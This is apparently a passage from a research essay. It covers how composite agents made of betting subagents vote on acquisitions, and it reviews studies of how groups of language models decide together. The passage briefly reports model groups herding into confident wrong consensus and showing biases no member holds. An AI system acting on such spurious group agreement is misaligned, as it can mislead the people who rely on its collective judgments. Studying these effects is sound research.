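Let W(s) be the total capacity in state s without the acquisition. Let wᵢ be member i's share of the wealth and pᵢ(s) the probability it assigns to state s. The unified agent's probability for s is q(s), the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ(s) over all members.

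1. After the bets, member i holds a fraction hᵢ(s) = wᵢ × pᵢ(s) / q(s) of the total in state s. These fractions add up to 1. In the example, member 1's fraction is 0.8 if E holds.
2. Suppose an acquisition changes the total to T(s) and gives member i the amount yᵢ(s). The member accepts only if its expected logarithm rises, which means that the sum over all states of pᵢ(s) × log[yᵢ(s) / (hᵢ(s) × W(s))] is positive.
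3. If every member accepts, we can multiply each of these sums by wᵢ and add them up, and the result is still positive. Since wᵢ × pᵢ(s) equals q(s) × hᵢ(s), the result is the sum over all states of q(s) × A(s), where A(s) is the sum over the members of hᵢ(s) × log[yᵢ(s) / (hᵢ(s) × W(s))].
4. A(s) is an average of logarithms, with the fractions hᵢ(s) as weights. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The average of the ratios inside the brackets is the sum of all the yᵢ(s) divided by W(s), or T(s)/W(s). So A(s) is at most log[T(s)/W(s)].
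5. The sum over all states of q(s) × log[T(s)/W(s)] is therefore positive, which means that the unified agent expects to gain and accepts.

The proof assumes that each member's initial share of total wealth is the same in every state. If the shares vary across states, the argument still works with each member's wealth valued at the betting odds.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove the result for prices and don't discuss acquisitions, but the two are related. Economists call a single agent that stands in for a whole market in this way a representative agent. The match is exact when the members receive an outside offer. If someone sells tickets on E at 0.4, member 1 will want 200 units if E holds and 33 if it does not, and member 2 will want 50 and 133. Together they will hold 250 if E holds and 167 if it does not, the same totals that a unified agent with 200 units and a probability of 0.5 would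 choose.

The match also holds over time. Once E occurs, member 1 controls 80 per cent of the capacity, so the average moves towards its beliefs, just as priority shifts between the principals of Critch and Russell's machine. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders betting 150 times on an event with a true chance of one half. The traders' beliefs were chosen at random and never changed, yet the price closely followed the observed frequency.

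The members may still refuse something that the unified agent would accept. Suppose an acquisition would raise the total to 400 if E held and cut it to 102 if it did not. The unified agent barely accepts, because the gain would double its capacity and the loss would cut it by slightly less than half. But member 2 would already get 160 units if E did not hold. Even if it received all 102 units in that case, it would need 242 units if E held to make up for the loss. That would leave member 1 with at most 158 units if E held and none if it did not, which is worse than the 160 and 40 it already has. So internal betting makes the composite agent at least as cautious as the unified one, and sometimes more so.

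The bet is still not sound. The members want it only because they disagree about E, and one of them will lose 60 units. Betting removes the waste, but the unanimity is still spurious.

### Members that bet only a little

At even odds, a stake of 10 units is already worth about as much to each member as the takeover, but other acquisitions could still tempt them. The table shows how much capacity an acquisition could destroy in both states and still win both votes if it split what remained four to one in favour of the winner, the division that suits the members best.

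| Stake | Winner / loser | Worth to each member, in sure units | Most an acquisition could destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 | 35 |
| 10 | 110 / 90 | 106 | 26 |
| 30 | 130 / 70 | 115 | 11 |
| 60 | 160 / 40 | 121 | 0 |

In the top row, members that cannot bet at all would give up as much as 35 of their 200 units for an acquisition that settled their disagreement. This may be the most realistic reason for a composite agent to want such an acquisition. A bet needs someone to check whether E happened and make the loser hand over the stake, but the takeover doesn't, because the facility itself will benefit one member or the other.

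An observer who sees only that the members' stakes are small cannot tell whether something limits the stakes or the members have doubts. Investors often stake a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as following the rule in full with a belief partway between one's own and the market's. Two members that bet half the Kelly amount, 30 units each, act as if they gave E probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. If those are the beliefs they would really act on, neither is confident enough to vote for the takeover, and neither wants to bet more. If instead a rule caps their stakes at 30 units while they remain 80 per cent confident, an acquisition that destroyed up to 11 units could still pass.

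The members may also be unable to bet on some events. *Incomplete-market CAPM equilibria in continuous time* (2024) finds that a representative agent still exists in such markets if everyone has quadratic utility, but that the approach fails for other utility functions. A composite agent whose members can bet on only some events may therefore have no equivalent single agent.

### Members that are not logarithmic

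Part of the result does not depend on logarithms. If the members can bet on everything and the betting settles at some odds, a member will prefer a new package of holdings only if it is worth more at those odds than what the member already holds. Otherwise the member could have bet its way to the new package. So if all the members prefer what an acquisition offers, the new total must be worth more at those odds than the old one. The members therefore cannot all prefer an acquisition that shrinks the total in every state, as the takeover does, whatever their attitudes to risk.

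The unified agent that matches the members' choices holds their average probability when their utility is logarithmic, but not in general. If both members have constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient of 2, they are more cautious than logarithmic members. If they give E probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.65, but their bets with each other balance at odds that correspond to a probability of about 0.68. Member 1 ends up with 120 units if E holds and 58 if it does not, and member 2 with 80 and 142. Both would then accept an equal share in an acquisition that adds one unit if E holds and loses two if it does not. A unified agent with the same attitude to risk and a probability of 0.65 would refuse it, but one with a probability of 0.68 would accept, so the members still have a unified counterpart.

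The direction and size of the difference depend on the members. *A note on heterogeneous beliefs with CRRA utilities* (2009) extends earlier work on logarithmic traders to traders with other whole-number coefficients of relative risk aversion, for whom the formulas are more complicated. In a model with two traders whose risk aversion is constant in a different sense, *Backward stochastic difference equations on lattices with application to market equilibrium analysis* (2023) finds that the less risk-averse trader's belief has the most effect on returns. In a composite agent like that, the least risk-averse member's forecast would have the most influence on which acquisitions the others supported.

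Risk-neutral members are a special case. They would bet everything against each other, so member 1 would have 200 units if E held and nothing otherwise, and member 2 the reverse. They would then accept an acquisition only if each expected it to raise the total. Suppose member 2 would accept some package in place of its 200 units. Member 1 would also consider that a good trade, because member 2 gets those units only if E fails, and member 1 thinks E more likely than member 2 does. Member 1 must also prefer its own new package to its old holdings, so it values the two packages together above the old total. The same argument works for member 2, so any unified risk-neutral agent whose belief lay between theirs would accept too.

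### Proposals that treat an agent as subagents

Whether a theory of subagents allows the takeover depends largely on whether it lets the members disagree about the facts.

*Why Subagents?* leaves out uncertainty, so its subagents have no beliefs to disagree about, but one of its examples is relevant to betting. A financial market behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto, but the members care only about their own holdings. When an outside offer arrives, they can rearrange those holdings among themselves until nobody objects. If the holdings include claims on uncertain events, this is internal betting. The pizza committee cannot do this because its two members share one pizza and have nothing private to stake.

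*Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, assumes a shared belief, and its example shows where the argument needs it. John prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John will veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would gain if they gave up these vetoes, because they would sometimes move from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. To keep the deal fair, each gives up his veto only with a certain probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

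The right probabilities depend on how often each offer comes, so the deal may break down if David expects far more offers of pepperoni than John does. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve this. The derivation above partly supports this suggestion for logarithmic members, since bets stop the committee from accepting anything the unified agent would refuse. For the committee to also accept everything the unified agent would, the members would have to sign a contract before they knew which offers were coming, and member 2 would have to agree in advance to possible losses from deals like the one with 400 and 102 units. Such contracts may be hard to write, and members may fail to agree on one if they conceal how much a deal is worth to them.

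*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) brings together several techniques that tend to maximise the expected logarithm of some quantity, including Kelly betting and Nash bargaining, which chooses the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. In its view of Kelly betting, the members are one person's hypotheses. Each owns a share of her wealth in proportion to its probability and bets the whole share on itself. These members disagree as much as possible, but they can bet with each other from the start. If an outside bookmaker keeps five cents of every dollar that a winner should receive, the members waste money by betting with him on both sides, because they could settle with one another for free. The takeover is the same kind of mistake, with a fee of 20 units.

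Richard Ngo's idea of coalitional agency also allows different beliefs. In his rough sketch, an agent consists of subagents that both cooperate and compete. They would combine their forecasts through a prediction market, choose plans by auction and settle conflicts of value by voting. Members 1 and 2 could bet on E in the prediction market, but Ngo leaves open whether they would win capacity, which each wants for its own sake, or only influence over the agent's forecasts. Influence alone might not satisfy a member that wanted the 160 units.

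In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which Ngo co-wrote, a member's probabilities also serve as its values, so it cannot disagree with another member about the facts without also disagreeing about what is good. In Mongin's examples, the two disagreements are independent. The paper proves that linear pooling cannot make any member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic (geometric) pooling can make all of them better off if there are at least three outcomes.

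Suppose each member gives a probability of 0.699 to an outcome they both favour, 0.3 to an outcome that suits only itself, and 0.001 to the one that suits only the other. With equal weights, their pool gives the shared favourite a probability of about 0.95, and each member's expected welfare rises from −0.62 to −0.53. They gain because pooling makes the outcomes they disagree about much less likely, whereas in the takeover they accept because of those outcomes.

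### Evidence from groups of language models

Researchers have recently begun to study how groups of language models make decisions together. None of the experiments below offers a group an acquisition that enriches different members in different states of the world, but several are relevant to the separate conditions.

Models that agree on an answer often explain it differently. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam and asked each to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. On average, two models chose the same answer 81 per cent of the time, but only 8.8 per cent of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. One pair agreed on 94 per cent of the answers and shared 9.3 per cent of the concepts.

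This is weaker evidence of spurious unanimity than it seems. When the researchers asked the same model the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3 to 14 per cent, so the models were about as inconsistent with themselves as with each other. Removing a cited concept from the question changed the answer in only 23 per cent of cases, so many of the concepts may have had little to do with the choice. Clinical concepts also differ from the probabilities and utilities that Mongin counts as reasons.

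*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares people with models on moral questions. In one case, someone gives an excuse involving a stolen car for not paying a toll. People and models all reject the excuse, but most people think it has nothing to do with the duty to pay, while the models call it morally wrong. The paper also finds that two models can match people's verdicts about equally often even though one's reasons are considerably further from people's than the other's. Medical researchers would like to use such differences as a warning sign. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) starts from the idea that if eight identical answers rest on knowledge, their justifications will agree, but if they rest on a shared error, the justifications will diverge because each is made up separately. A composite agent could apply a similar check to its members' votes.

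It is also uncertain whether members would still disagree about E after discussing it. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) looked for group polarization, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already favoured. None of the three models tested showed it. When the members' initial ratings were most spread out, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, their consensus moved 0.58 points towards the centre. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews earlier work in which debate between models improved factual accuracy but also led some models to conform or abandon correct answers. In one experiment with seven agents, denser connections between them sped up agreement but made a confident wrong consensus more likely.

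If this is typical, members that talk for long enough may lose the disagreement that the takeover requires. That would help little if they all came to share a false belief about E, because their unanimity would then be genuine and any action that followed from it would pass the shared-belief test.

Risk attitudes seem to last longer. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), Okada, Garg and colleagues gave 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents a foraging game that people had already played. The agents chose among nine numbered locations, where higher numbers brought larger rewards but a greater risk of capture by a predator. A short description in the prompt made each agent cautious, neutral or bold. The agents played alone first and then in 400 fixed pairs. Each pair foraged at the midpoint of its members' choices and shared the doubled rewards and losses equally.

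When they played alone, the cautious agents chose an average location of 3.1 and the bold ones 7.2. Pairs with one of each foraged at 5.9, a little above the midpoint. Across all the pairs, partners moved towards each other, as people do, but the cautious agents moved further than the bold ones, the opposite of the human pattern. The agents also reacted much less to their partners from one round to the next than people did. The measure of how strongly a player closed the gap with its partner was 0.08 for the agents and 0.37 for people.

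The experiment could not produce spurious unanimity like that in the takeover, because neither partner had a veto and both always received the same share. It does suggest that a composite agent assembled from models might take more risk than its cautious members would like. A line or two in a prompt set an agent's risk attitude, so a developer could give members different attitudes by accident. Members built from different models may also differ without such a prompt. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally took fewer risks as the pressure rose, but by different amounts.

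Such members may not act on their probabilities at all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put groups of models in a game where each player can pay into a common fund to avert a collective loss. Most models paid about their fair share however likely the loss was, even when there was no risk. When asked separately, several of them ranked the two choices correctly and changed the ranking as the risk changed, but they still paid the same amount. When the instructions stated that only a player's own payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and its fair share when the risk was high.

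A model like this could vote for the takeover without its estimate of E influencing its vote. Its agreement with another member would be neither genuine nor spurious in Mongin's sense, because its vote would not be based on a probability. The betting argument would not apply either, since it assumes that members trade until their expected benefits are equal.

Groups may also have preferences that their members do not. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three models discussed moral dilemmas and then reflected in private. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), such groups reached more utilitarian judgements than single models, and groups that had to settle on a shared convention could show a bias that no member had alone. Measuring each member's probabilities and utilities separately might therefore fail to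 predict how they would vote together.

An experimenter could test the takeover directly with two model agents. She could give them 100 units each and different reports about E, let them exchange the reports, and record the highest price each would pay for a ticket on E. She could then offer them the takeover once when they can bet with each other and once when they cannot. If they weigh E as the theory assumes, they should accept only when they cannot bet, and only if their ticket prices are far apart. If they accept regardless of their ticket prices, their beliefs about E do not explain their agreement.
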